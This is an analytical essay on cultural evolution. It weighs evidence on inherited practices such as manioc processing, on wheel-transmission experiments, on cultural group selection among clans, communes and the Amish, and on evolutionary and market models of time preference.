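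Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day processing cassava. The forum thread *Cassavas* reproduces a passage in which Henrich imagines a mother who drops any steps that seem unnecessary. If she stopped once the bitterness had gone, her family would eat earlier and nobody would be sick that night. Any harm might take years to appear, and she would have little reason to connect it with dinner. Her neighbours' experience wouldn't help either, because people who follow the full procedure rarely see anyone with cyanide poisoning. Henrich concludes that selection has favoured people who often trust inherited practices more than their own judgement.

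A rough calculation shows how hard the lesson would be to learn. Suppose that skipping the last step destroys 2% of the families who skip it each generation, and that taking the step has no drawbacks. In a village with twenty families who skip it, there is a 67% chance that none of them will be destroyed in a given generation. Selection can still act on the difference. If 10% of families take the step at first and each family teaches only its own children, the careful families will outnumber the others after about 109 generations, or 2,700 years. But if the extra work left careful families with 2% fewer surviving children, the practice would not spread.

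### Did taste do the work?

*Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, by Mercier and Morin, presents the most direct challenge. They point out that the early steps are hard work but obviously make the root less bitter and prevent immediate sickness. Only the final wait lacks an obvious benefit, and it takes almost no effort. When they asked Dufour whether the wait affected the food, she replied that it gives the bread a sourer taste and a more bread-like texture, both of which the Tukanoans prefer, and that people often comment on how well a woman makes her bread.

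This makes the example of the tempted mother less convincing. If she baked the bread early, her family might complain the same evening. But people often come to like the food they grew up with, so the Tukanoans may have acquired the taste from a practice that conformity had preserved. Mercier and Morin suggest giving both kinds of bread to people from many cultures. If people who had never eaten manioc also preferred the fermented kind, its taste could explain the practice without any selection against slow poisoning. Manioc would then be poor evidence that cultural selection can respond to delayed harms, though the practice would still prevent them.

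Processing also may not explain the Tukanoans' health. *Manioc and Maniacs* (2019), a blog post about the book, repeats Henrich's claim that American societies have relied on bitter manioc for thousands of years without signs of chronic poisoning. The LessWrong reviewer DirectedEvolution asks whether Tukanoans might instead have evolved a metabolism that removes cyanide better. Dufour's measurements show that the processing removes cyanide, but they can't show how ill Tukanoans would become without it.

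A reader of Mercier and Morin's post supported Henrich with evidence from a book by the physician Hans Rosling. In 1981 Rosling was a district doctor in Mozambique during an outbreak of paralysis. Everyone there knew that cassava needed three days of processing, but nobody had heard of anyone being poisoned. After a terrible harvest, the government offered record prices for processed cassava. Poor farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate unprocessed roots from the fields. Mercier replied that these appeared to be acute symptoms, whose cause people could often work out. But by Rosling's account, finding the cause took an investigation. The tradition had worked so well that people had forgotten its purpose by the time they had a strong reason to break it.

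Taste and sickness could also have guided people in building the procedure one step at a time. Fogarty and Hoyle (2026), in *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes*, assign approximate values to four common steps. Peeling removes 50% of the cyanide present, soaking for a day removes 31%, and boiling removes 45%. Grating removes none by itself but increases the share removed by soaking to 41%. Using all four steps leaves about 16% of the original cyanide.

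Cooks could discover these steps in 24 different orders. In 12 of them, every new step lowers the remaining cyanide. In the other 12, cooks have to start grating the roots before they learn to soak them, and grating without soaking does no good. Fogarty and Hoyle stress that their values are only for illustration, and real procedures vary. Still, the example counts against the claim by one of Henrich's admirers that the whole process fails if someone skips a step. Taste might stop being a sufficient guide when cooks add grating to the other three steps, because this reduces the remaining cyanide only from 19% to 16%, a difference they might not notice.

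### The wheel experiment

Nobody recorded how manioc processing began, so psychologists have tried to watch people in the laboratory improve a technology whose workings are hard to understand. In 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment with students in Lille, France. Each student tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set in any of 12 positions, which gives 20,736 possible arrangements.

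Two things determine the wheel's speed. It turns more easily when the weights are close to the axle, because this lowers its moment of inertia (its resistance to changes in rotation). It also gets a better start if its centre of mass is off the axle, where it helps pull the wheel round. The fastest wheel has to balance these effects.

The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards they took a ten-question test, choosing which of two wheels would be faster in each question. The average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first students in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth, which reduced the time for one metre from about 29 seconds to 25. The maximum possible speed was about 154 metres per hour. The average test score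 hardly changed, from 4.6 to 4.5 out of ten.

In another 14 chains, the students could also write down a theory of how the wheel worked and pass it on. Speed improved at a similar rate, and understanding was only slightly better by the last generation. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about inertia, 17 received one about the centre of mass, and only six received one that covered both. The other 18 received irrelevant theories. Students with an inertia theory mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better on test questions about inertia than students without a theory, but worse on questions about the centre of mass. The reverse was true for students with a centre-of-mass theory. A partly correct theory kept students from trying arrangements that could have taught them about the factor it left out.

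Derex and his colleagues noted that the students did not search at random, even without a theory. Their wheels tended to have the centre of mass in the middle or upper right, where it helped the wheel accelerate. The students had useful intuitions, so the experiment shows that designs can improve without accurate understanding, but not that they can improve by blind mutation.

### Did the students really learn nothing?

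François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon suspected that students had learned more than the test showed. A post about their work, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, explains that each question offered "no difference" as a third answer, which was always wrong. Students who expected the three answers to be equally common might have chosen it about a third of the time. Anyone who did so could score at most about 6.7 out of ten, however well they understood the wheel.

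In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the apparatus and wrote two new tests of 24 questions without that option. They also tested a control group that had never used the wheel. This time understanding increased over the generations along with speed. They took this as evidence for technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical objects behave. Osiurak and Reynaud had already argued in *The elephant in the room* that most accounts of cumulative technology concentrate on social skills such as imitation and teaching and may neglect this ability.

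The new result makes it hard to argue that people learn nothing while a technology improves, but it is less clear that their learning caused the improvement. A student who inherits a fast wheel may learn from seeing it, so understanding could rise with speed even if copying caused most of the improvement. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, a later paper by Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues, again contrasts blind copying with an account based on reasoning. If learners reason about an object in similar ways, they should tend to change it in similar directions, and improvement would depend less on lucky mistakes.

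Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 participants, who all passed on written theories. In one condition they also answered questions about their reasoning as they worked, and in another they passed on their best two wheels instead of their last two. Neither change made much difference. Wheel speed rose over the generations, as before, and was unrelated to scores on the test of paired wheels. But the quality of the written theories, marked from 0 to 4, rose by about 0.4 per generation until the fourth, and better theories were associated with faster wheels.

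Högberg and colleagues reasonably conclude that the original experiment's paired test measured the wrong skill, because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. But under their own measure, a participant could inherit a good theory and pass it on in much the same words without understanding it. The fifth participants wrote worse theories, probably because they knew nobody would read them, so how much someone writes down depends partly on motivation.

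All three experiments used people from universities, who had some idea of how physical objects behave. They could also see each wheel's speed in under a minute. The experiments support the idea that a technology can improve faster than its users' ability to explain it, but they did not test practices whose benefits take years to appear.

### What Hadza bow makers know

Harris, Boyd and Wood (2021), in *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology*, studied opacity in a technology that people depend on for food, the bows of the Hadza in northern Tanzania. More than 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and boys start making their own as young as three. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), the researchers interviewed 64 skilled bow makers aged 15 to 77 in five camps.

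They asked whether an arrow would fly faster if the bow were harder to pull, or if there were more space between the string and the inside of the bow. Other questions concerned noise, which can alert an animal. The questions directly test for a causal model because they concern the effects of deliberate changes, including changes that a bow maker might never have tried.

The Hadza understood some of the mechanical trade-offs in their bows but not others. Older men did not know more than younger ones, and the study found no sign of a few experts who understood much more than the rest. Some features of the bows seemed to follow custom rather than an attempt to get the best performance. *Cultural evolution* (2021), Henrich's comment on the study, says the findings suggest that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding.

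The word "complete" matters because Harris told ASU News that some key features of the bows were more likely to be associated with causal knowledge, and that researchers should not treat understanding and blind tradition as mutually exclusive. We also can't tell from the interviews what the people who first developed the design knew. They may have understood features that later makers merely copied. The Gothenburg criticism may also apply, because a man who can feel when a bow is wrong may be unable to answer a question about it.

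Makers with only partial understanding can make a very good bow from familiar materials, but that understanding is less useful if the right wood disappears. A maker who knows what each feature does can redesign the bow around a different wood, while one who knows only the traditional shape has to start experimenting. Tradition can preserve a design, but the makers' causal knowledge affects how many new conditions they can cope with.

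### Does deliberate design make culture different?

Many social scientists think examples like these leave out what is distinctive about culture. The sociologist Ted Benton wrote that people act intentionally to produce outcomes they anticipate, so they are not blind watchmakers. The psychologist Nick Chater described cultural change as the work of "sighted watchmakers". On this view, a Darwinian theory of culture fails from the start because people invent things to solve problems.

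Mesoudi, one of the researchers behind the wheel experiment, replied that such critics confuse foresight with clairvoyance. A clairvoyant inventor would know what would work, so selection would have no role. Human inventors can only predict, and some of their predictions are wrong, so their inventions still vary in success and people copy some more than others.

Mesoudi also argued that biology has a kind of foresight. Rats that fall ill readily learn to avoid a taste or smell they encountered beforehand, but not a sight or sound. This bias helps them because food is the usual cause of stomach illness, and they identify food best by taste and smell. Honeybees learning to recognise a flower rely most on scent, then colour, then shape, which is also how these cues rank in reliability in nature. In both cases, past selection has made useful learning more likely. Mesoudi calls these biases teleonomic,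 in Mayr's sense.

Mesoudi makes a similar point about mutation. In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many separate colonies of bacteria and then exposed them to a virus. The colonies differed widely in resistance, as one would expect if mutations had arisen by chance before the virus arrived. Later work showed that starving *E. coli* cells mutate faster. This produces more variation when their present traits are failing, but it doesn't favor the particular mutation they need.

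Mesoudi also argues that people foresee the results of inventions poorly. Thomas Edison expected offices to use his phonograph for dictation and opposed its use for music, which became its main purpose. X-rays, penicillin and Teflon were accidental discoveries. James Watson and Francis Crick found the structure of DNA partly by trying to fit models together until one worked. Even Edison's successes depended heavily on general habits, such as reusing components and pursuing several lines of work at once. Mesoudi compares these habits to the rats' bias, because both make success more likely without guaranteeing it.

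He admits that researchers may have chosen cases that suit their argument, and proposes a systematic database of inventions. Critics who rely on examples of successful planning have the same problem. A list of lucky discoveries can't show how common luck is until someone collects the failures and successes together. People can also use foresight to develop something they discovered by accident. Once they knew that penicillin killed bacteria, they could make it on purpose for patients who were not yet ill.

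Mesoudi's reply refutes the claim that foresight rules out cultural selection, but it doesn't show that foresight makes little difference. He accepts that people can imagine situations with no precedent, which biological evolution cannot do. People can also organise a search in ways that genes cannot. Fogarty and Hoyle describe a technology with many parts that people divide into modules and improve separately before combining the results. If twelve parts each need changing once, a single search takes twelve steps, but three groups working at the same time on four parts each need only four steps. The method can fail because the best modules may not fit together and communication takes effort. In their models, people who search only a few of the possible modules are sometimes less likely to find the best design than people who search the whole technology.

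The critics are therefore right that deliberate design changes where new variants come from and which ones people try. The examples are weaker evidence on whether designers can foresee distant consequences. Edison knew that his machine would record and reproduce sound, but he was wrong about what millions of other people would want to do with it. The government that deliberately raised the price of cassava in 1981 presumably understood that farmers would sell more. It did not foresee that some of them would eat raw roots and lose the use of their legs.

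### How far ahead a tradition can reach

A Tukanoan woman who ferments her manioc this week may prevent an illness that would otherwise appear years from now. On Henrich's account, she does so because the practice helped earlier families or those who copied them, while on Mercier and Morin's, she may do it because she likes the bread. Either way, the practice can prevent illness years later without anyone predicting it. But selection could have favoured it for preventing illness only after some people had fallen ill.

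This limits what a tradition can do about a new danger. Traders brought manioc to Africa only in the last few centuries. African communities have developed effective ways to process it, but konzo still occurs, and harm to children may begin as early as age one, when they switch from breast milk to manioc porridge. Hunger and poverty cause some of these cases, as they did in 1981, so the comparison with the Amazon is not a clean test. Still, the first people to receive the crop had no inherited protection, because none of their ancestors had suffered from eating it.

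Competition between groups could also spread a protective custom if groups without it did worse, but this too would require the harm to occur somewhere first. Someone who understands the chemistry of cyanide can test a new variety of manioc in a laboratory before anyone eats it.

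## Whether competition between cultural groups gives history a direction

In what researchers call cultural group selection, norms and practices spread because the groups that have them outlast other groups, absorb them or attract imitators. For example, safe ways of preparing a food could spread before anyone could test it in a laboratory, if groups that used dangerous methods shrank or broke up and groups with safer ones took their land. If the same kinds of norms keep spreading this way, history may have a direction that nobody planned.

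Early Christianity is a well-known candidate for selection between cultural groups. In *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, Aron Vallinder summarises the sociologist Rodney Stark's argument that Christians survived two great Roman plagues more often than their neighbours because they cared for one another. In Stark's account, they also had more children and forbade the killing of infant girls. He estimates that the number of Christians grew from 1,000 in AD 40 to 34 million in AD 350, which takes growth of only 40% a decade over 31 decades (1.4^31 ≈ 34,000). A steady advantage was therefore enough, but these figures don't show how much of it came from nursing, births or conversion.

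Unlike the other two processes, conversion can spread a norm without anyone dying. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* distinguishes cases in which one group outcompetes another from cases in which individuals copy a successful group or move to it. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives the example of lobster fishers, who can see a radio antenna on a rival gang's boat and buy one themselves. They can't see a good bookkeeping system, but it will still become more common if gangs without one tend to go out of business. Copying can spread a practice within a season, but only if people can recognise its benefits. Selection through the failure of groups is much slower, but it can favour practices whose benefits nobody notices.

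### How groups stay different

On the islands threatened by the fungus, seeds from unprotected islands could ruin a protective trait. Human groups exchange members far more often, which might erase the differences between them before selection could act.

Conformity can prevent this. Suppose everyone in a village follows a useful custom, and in each generation newcomers who don't follow it replace 10% of the adults. If each child copies one adult at random, only 35% of the village will follow the custom after ten generations. If each child instead looks at three adults and does what most of them do, which doesn't require knowing what the custom is for, the share levels off at about 93%.

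Punishing people who break a norm has a similar effect, but Vallinder points out that punishment can sustain any behaviour that demands an equal sacrifice, including behaviour that benefits nobody. It can keep a village sharing food or observing a pointless taboo. Competition between groups is one explanation of why useful norms might become more common than useless ones.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that culture has the clear lines of descent that selection needs. According to *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, he argues that people combine what they learn from many others with their own experience, so a practice has no single parent. This is a serious problem for tracing one person's way of making a bow, but it matters less for a whole village, whose children may learn from many adults and still end up much like the previous generation. But villages also borrow from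 one another. Carlos Santana and colleagues, writing about religious syncretism in 2016, note that less successful groups usually adopt only some of a successful group's traits, and that cultural group selection may not explain which ones.

### How long a useful norm takes to spread

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how often groups die out, in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* Peter Turchin reports their figures in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, 18% of clans disappeared in each generation of 25 years. Rates in New Guinea ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. When a defeated clan disappeared, most of its members survived and joined other clans where they had relatives.

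These rates limit how fast a norm can spread this way. Suppose 10% of clans have a norm that protects them completely, the others die out at the median rate, and surviving clans take over the empty land in proportion to their numbers. The odds that a clan has the norm then rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.833, or about 1.2, each generation. The norm takes 24 generations, or 600 years, to reach 90% of clans. At the highest extinction rate it takes about 290 years, and at the lowest about 6,800. If the norm only halves the risk of extinction, it takes about 1,150 years at the median rate.

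Extinction among clans is therefore too slow to explain a change that happened within a few generations, but fast enough to have spread many norms since people began farming. The extinction rate also limits how late a norm's benefit can arrive and still help the norm spread. At the median rate, a clan lasts about 150 years on average, and only 2.6% of clans last for 500. A norm that does nothing useful for its first 500 years would have to survive until then by luck or for some other reason. Selection among clans can favor norms whose benefits arrive later than selection among individuals can, but only by a century or two.

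### Why some communes last

American communes fail much faster than New Guinea clans, which makes it easier to study what helps them last. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) cites a study of 143 communes founded before 1900. After ten years, 63% of the religious communes still existed, compared with 17% of the secular ones. This is equivalent to losing 4.5% of the surviving religious communes and 16% of the surviving secular ones each year.

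One explanation is that members of a religious commune expect their reward in the next life, so a few bad harvests don't show that the commune has failed. Another is costly signalling. Fasting or giving up one's possessions deters people who only want a share of the food, so those who stay can trust one another to work. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this theory using the rules of 83 nineteenth-century communes. Religious communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer, but strictness made no clear difference to secular ones. The founders may have chosen their rules to please God, without knowing the rules would keep freeloaders away.

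Bader and colleagues challenge the importance of religion with more recent evidence. They traced 454 communes and found that 86% of the religious ones survived from 1995 to 2000, compared with 78% of the others. When they adjusted for size, age, land ownership and other characteristics, the effect of religion was no longer statistically significant. Larger and older communes were more likely to survive, as were those that owned their land. Charging a fee to join, pooling income and living in the countryside might each deter freeloaders, but none had a significant effect on survival.

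They conclude that religion has no simple, direct effect, but their data don't support a conclusion that strong. A religious commune's odds of survival were about 1.8 times those of a secular one before the adjustment and about 1.5 times afterwards. Only 233 communes had complete data, so the adjusted estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. Adjusting for age may also have hidden part of the effect, because if religion had helped communes survive before 1995, the religious ones would have been older by then. The directory that supplied the data also left out traditional monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are among the strictest communities.

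Even if strict religious communes last longer than others, later communes will be no more durable than earlier ones unless founders copy the survivors or successful communes grow and split. Many founders start from their own ideas instead.

### What the Amish growth rate implies

The Amish, Christian communities in North America known for travelling by horse and buggy, do grow and split. The political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued in 2010 that, like other religious groups such as the Hutterites and Haredi (strictly Orthodox) Jews, they have large families and succeed in keeping their children in the faith. If so, these groups' share of the population will grow as birth rates elsewhere fall. Vallinder adds that a later assessment found that growth may be slowing in some of them.

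The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts the Amish population of the United States and Canada at 421,200, up from about 318,390 in 2017. The average couple has five or more children, and at least 85% of children join the church as young adults. Hardly any outsiders join. The profile gives a doubling time of about 20 years, but its own recent figures imply slower growth. Population projections over 200 years depend heavily on which rate is used.

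| Growth rate used | Per year | Amish in 2226 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 20 years | 3.5% | 431 million |
| Average since 2017 | 3.2% | 211 million |
| Latest year | 2.5% | 58 million |

The latest year's estimates may be misleading. According to Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026), the estimated population of the large settlement around Holmes County, Ohio, fell slightly, perhaps because families moved away or because of how the Young Center counted them.

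None of these rates has to last. If every child grows up and marries, a group grows in each generation by

growth factor = (children per couple ÷ 2) × share of children who stay

If Amish couples have five children and 85% of those children stay in the community, the population grows by a factor of 2.125 each generation. After eight generations of 25 years, there would be about 175 million Amish. If couples had three children instead, the factor would be 1.275 and there would be about 2.9 million. If only 70% of those three children stayed, there would be about 620,000, not many more than now. At 85% retention, the population stops growing once couples have fewer than about 2.4 children.

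Children can also keep their parents' faith but have smaller families. The Young Center lists affordable farmland and non-farm work among the reasons the Amish start new settlements. A couple who have left farming may see less reason to have a seventh child, even if they remain devout. Selection can keep favouring high fertility only if people raised in large families go on having large families in conditions their parents never faced.

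The Amish may also change as they grow. Amish America reports that the community around Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, has recently split into several factions, some much more progressive than others. The official count covers only groups that use horses and buggies, so a faction that took up cars would drop out even if every member kept the same beliefs. The success of the Amish therefore depends, like that of Latin, on how closely descendants must resemble their ancestors to be counted.

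A population of 58 million would give the Amish a large influence on North America, but numbers alone would not give them control. They would have to maintain their way of life despite new laws, land shortages and disputes among themselves. To control more than their own communities, they would also have to affect what their neighbours do. So far they have mostly tried to live apart from society, and as pacifists they rely on others to defend the country.

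### Cooperation, and the risk of fixing values early

Vallinder thinks that competition between groups has already changed human life by favouring cooperation on an ever larger scale. Families that united into clans could defeat separate families, and clans that united into tribes could defeat separate clans. Each step created a new conflict, because loyalty to one's clan can damage the tribe. Groups that controlled nepotism therefore had an advantage. This process led towards nation states without anyone needing to foresee them.

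Vallinder concludes that people who want to influence the distant future should be wary of fixing their values early. Much of what humans rely on came from trial and error over many generations, and individuals have often done badly without it. In 1860, a party of explorers in Australia ran out of food and made bread from nardoo, a plant they had seen Aboriginal people eat. They did not know the full procedure that makes it safe, and some of them starved while eating it. Making an institution permanent ends the trial and error that might have improved it, and even the best institution available now may not suit later conditions. He adds that we find some values of almost every earlier period horrifying, and later generations will probably think the same of ours.

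The danger would be greatest if someone could make values permanent. Vallinder discusses an argument by Lukas Finnveden and colleagues that advanced artificial intelligence might allow this, because a machine could keep an exact copy of a goal and pursue it without ageing or dying. He thinks that, for now, societies should lock in only what keeps other options open. The philosopher William MacAskill suggests free speech, fairly free migration and international rules that stop any one country from dominating the rest.

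This is a good argument for keeping variety, but a weaker one for relying on competition to select good norms. Competition favours norms that spread, and these need not be good for the people who live by them, as the poor health of early farmers shows. The pressures that favoured cooperation within tribes also favoured conquering neighbouring tribes. Vallinder accepts that people would have to give better values a better chance of spreading. That requires some knowledge of cause and effect, though much less than designing an ideal society would. For example, a government can let people leave places they dislike without knowing what the best place would be.

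### Whether selection among cultures has weakened

Hanson now worries that competition between cultures is too weak. He argues that the world once had many cultures that changed slowly, and that war, famine and disease removed those with harmful norms. There are now fewer distinct cultures, badly adapted ones survive because of wealth and peace, and norms can change within a generation. Hanson calls the result cultural drift and thinks very low birth rates are a clear sign of it.

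The island formula, 1 − *u*/*d*, shows how this could happen. If groups lose a useful trait at a rate *u* of 5% per generation, and those without it die out at the New Guinea median rate *d* of 16.7%, about 70% of groups keep the trait. If peace reduces *d* to 4%, every group eventually loses it. Faster internal change has the same effect because it raises *u*.

A reader's comment on Hanson's post *Cultural Network Structure* supports his concern about variety with an analogy from ecology. The number of species on an island rises roughly as its area to the power of 0.29. If an island were split into ten equal ones, each would have about 51% as many species as the original, so together they could have up to five times as many as the original. Real islands share many of their species, so the total would be lower. There is some evidence of a similar loss of variety among governments. Vallinder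 repeats MacAskill's observation that no country allowed trials that deliberately infected volunteers to test the vaccines developed in early 2020.

More frequent extinction would not necessarily help, though. *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity* simulated small Palaeolithic groups and found that when groups died out often, their innovations were lost with them, so cultural diversity fell and improvements accumulated more slowly. This shows that the extinctions Hanson regards as a safeguard can reduce the variety he also wants. However, the model covered only traits that made no difference to survival, so it doesn't show what happens to useful norms.

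Imitation and migration are a more direct reply, because they allow selection to continue in a peaceful world. A poor country can copy the laws of a rich one, and its citizens can move there. Selection of this kind works less well on the norms that worry Hanson most. People can see that another country is rich, but the effects of a low birth rate take decades to appear. Those who copy successful people may also copy their small families.

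Whether low fertility is harmful is also debatable. A couple who want one child and have one get what they want, even if they leave few descendants. Hanson can answer that a culture with too few children will eventually give way to one with more, whatever its members prefer. The Amish figures suggest that he may be right, but also that selection among cultures has not stopped. This selection could take centuries to have much effect, and by then the high-fertility groups might have changed as well.

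### Which outcomes happened more than once

If competition gives history a direction, societies with little contact should have ended up alike. The Americas are the best test, because their peoples had almost no contact with Eurasia from the end of the last ice age until 1492. People in both hemispheres took up farming and later had cities, kings, tribute and writing. The change could be gradual. *The Origins of Agriculture as a Natural Experiment in Cultural Evolution* describes Jarmo, a Near Eastern village of about 9,000 years ago, whose people processed seeds with much the same technology as earlier gatherers but no longer moved with the seasons. The first states in Mesopotamia appeared about 3,500 years later.

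New Guinea had farming almost as early as the Near East, and very intense warfare, but no large states. Turchin attributes this to the scale of the fighting. Clans often destroyed one another, but mountains and forests protected whole language groups, and the island still has more than a thousand languages. On the open Eurasian steppe, a successful people could spread for thousands of kilometres. Turchin proposed this explanation already knowing the outcome, and a reader of his post suggested instead that states rarely arise except near existing ones, and New Guinea had none to copy.

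Broader evidence gives Turchin some support. Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020) mapped the largest societies of Africa and Eurasia over 3,000 years. These societies were more common where people had farmed for longer and where the steppe was closer, which the researchers used as a sign of more intense warfare. They found no such link with naturally productive land. But distance from the steppe is an indirect measure of war and could also reflect trade or the spread of ideas.

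Isolation can lead in a different direction. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* reports that when Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had the simplest technology of any human group known at the time. We would expect this if skills decline when few people are available to copy them, although one case can't establish the cause.

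The evidence favours a driven trend towards larger societies, at least where groups were in contact and the land allowed armies to move. Human groups started small, so random changes in size could also have produced larger societies through a passive trend, like the path of Gould's drunkard. But in that case many more small societies should have survived, as bacteria did. Nearly everyone now lives in a state, and very few independent bands or tribes remain.

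The particular languages, religions and customs of the winners look much more accidental. Both hemispheres had priests, but nothing like Christianity arose independently in the Americas. The choice of a tool could also have lasting effects. Vallinder cites evidence that societies that traditionally farmed with the plough, which required more physical strength than other methods, still have less equal gender norms than other societies.

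The Industrial Revolution is harder to classify because it happened only once. The historian Walter Scheidel argues that it began in Europe partly because no empire reunited the continent after Rome fell, which left its states competing. Industry then spread around the world so quickly that nobody can observe whether China or anywhere else would have developed it independently a few centuries later.

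## Whether competition favours patience and accurate beliefs

States and families can compete for centuries without any of them planning that far ahead. Hanson expects competition to produce long-term planners eventually, but this can happen only if patience brings more descendants or more wealth along the way. Biologists and economists have modelled when it does.

### How much patience genes should produce

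Suppose a bird can raise a chick this year, or save its strength and raise one next year. If it has a 90% chance of living until then, next year's chick is worth 0.9 of this year's. If the population is also growing by 5% a year, a chick raised now will have become an average of 1.05 birds by next year, so the later chick is worth about 0.86.

Genes that make birds weigh the two chicks this way spread fastest. *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) explains the basic rule: the evolved discount rate equals the death rate plus the rate of population growth. The discount rate is how quickly a benefit loses weight in a decision as it moves further into the future. Predators kill fewer birds than ground-dwelling mammals of similar size, which is apparently why birds put more into maintaining their bodies, and perhaps also into rearing their young.

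For humans, the rule gives a low discount rate. The population hardly grew over most of human evolution, and estimated death rates among hunter-gatherers range from 1% a year at age 10 to 4% at age 60. People seem to discount the future faster than the rule implies.

Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, proposed that sexual reproduction explains the difference. Suppose a mother can use some food now, or invest it for her daughter, who will receive the proceeds when she is as old as her mother is today. The daughter has a 50% chance of carrying any particular rare gene of her mother's. A gene for investing therefore spreads only if the daughter gains more than twice what her mother gives up. At the break-even point, the investment doubles in one generation:

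yearly rate = ln 2 ÷ generation length + population growth rate

With a generation of 28 years and a constant population, the rate is about 2.5% a year. Rogers used 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, and got 2.4%, which he thought was reasonably close to actual long-term interest rates.

At 2.4% a year, a benefit to one descendant a thousand years from now has about one 26-billionth of the weight of the same benefit today. But the weight halves each generation only if the benefit goes to a single descendant. In a constant population, a mother has two surviving children on average, each with half her genes, so a benefit that all her descendants could enjoy in full would keep its weight. Few legacies can be shared this way, since heirs usually have to divide what they inherit.

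Rogers also calculated how the rate should change with age. A woman of 20 should discount a benefit to her survival at 5.9% a year if it is five years away, and at an average of 3.2% if it is twenty years away. Her rate is high because she has most of her childbearing ahead of her, so surviving now does more to pass on her genes than surviving later. For delays of over 50 years, people of all ages should discount at about 2%. Raising life expectancy from 20 years to 80 made little difference, because when people die younger, the population stays constant only if they have more children.

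The Overcoming Bias reader who blamed ageing argued that people transfer little to their future selves because they will be old by then, even if their children are clones. The objection works well for short delays, and Rogers's own high rates for young adults come from declining fertility. But ageing doesn't explain why a benefit to a daughter should count for less in selection than the same benefit to her mother at the same age. If the daughter were a clone and the population constant, Rogers's rate over a whole generation would be zero.

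In a comment on *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, Robson and Szentes (2008) found a more serious problem. A 20-year-old mother saving for her newborn's twentieth birthday needs 3.5% interest a year to double her money, while a 30-year-old mother saving for her newborn's thirtieth needs only 2.3%. No single interest rate is the break-even rate for both, so the theory doesn't predict one. In Robson and Szentes's worked example, parents save for newborns, but the children use the money before they reach their parents' age. Parents save nothing for the kind of gift on which Rogers based his calculation. He also ignored the chance that the daughter would die before receiving it.

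Sexual reproduction might even make people more patient. In a later model by Robson and colleagues, parents devote fewer resources to their children and more to their own survival, because each child carries only half their genes. This makes them more likely to live long enough to receive a delayed benefit. The model also suggests that young adults are too impatient given their death rates, and older adults too patient.

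Another possible reason for impatience is risk that everyone shares. *Impatience and aggregate risk* (Collins) describes a population that either doubles or dies out each year. Selection favours members who discount as if the doubling will continue, even though the population's expected size is constant. This is because the only populations with any descendants are those that have doubled every year, and in these a child born now will have become two people by next year. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2009) shows that shared risks to survival raise the evolved discount rate above the sum of the death rate and the population growth rate.

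The models disagree about the discount rate and how it changes with age. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* concludes that the rate is probably U-shaped over a lifetime, whereas Rogers's rates for short delays peak in young adulthood. But none of the models implies that selection would favour saving for strangers who will live a thousand years from now.

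### How a market selects among traders

Markets can also select for patience, by changing shares of wealth rather than shares of a population. Suppose two traders each have $100 and bet every year on the toss of a fair coin. The accurate trader knows the coin is fair. His discount factor is 0.97, meaning a benefit next year counts 97% as much to him as one this year. The patient trader has a discount factor of 0.98 but thinks heads has a 55% chance.

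Each trader bets a share of his wealth equal to his discount factor and splits it according to his beliefs. This is the best plan for someone whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what he spends. The accurate trader spends $3 and bets $48.50 on each side. The patient trader spends $2 and bets $53.90 on heads and $44.10 on tails. The traders then divide the whole pot in proportion to what each bet on the side that came up.

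After heads, the patient trader has 1.111 times as much as the accurate one, and after tails he has 0.909 times as much. One head and one tail multiply his wealth relative to the accurate trader's by about 1.01, so he slowly pulls ahead despite his mistake. If he instead thinks heads has a 60% chance, he bets $58.80 on heads and $39.20 on tails. One head and one tail then multiply his relative wealth by 0.98, and he eventually loses almost everything.

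We can give each trader a score that determines the long-run result:

score = ln(discount factor) − divergence

divergence = ½ ln(½ ÷ *q*) + ½ ln(½ ÷ (1 − *q*))

where *q* is the chance he gives to heads. The divergence measures how far his beliefs are from the truth, and it is zero when *q* is one half. The trader with the highest score ends up with nearly all the wealth.

| Discount factor | Belief in heads | ln(discount factor) | Divergence | Score |
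|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 50% | −0.0305 | 0 | −0.0305 |
| 0.98 | 55% | −0.0202 | 0.0050 | −0.0252 |
| 0.98 | 60% | −0.0202 | 0.0204 | −0.0406 |

The patient trader breaks even if he thinks the chance of heads is about 57%. Patience can therefore make up for a worse model of the world, but only up to a point. The process is also slow. Even if he thinks the chance is 55%, the accurate trader has about a 5% chance of being richer after a thousand tosses.

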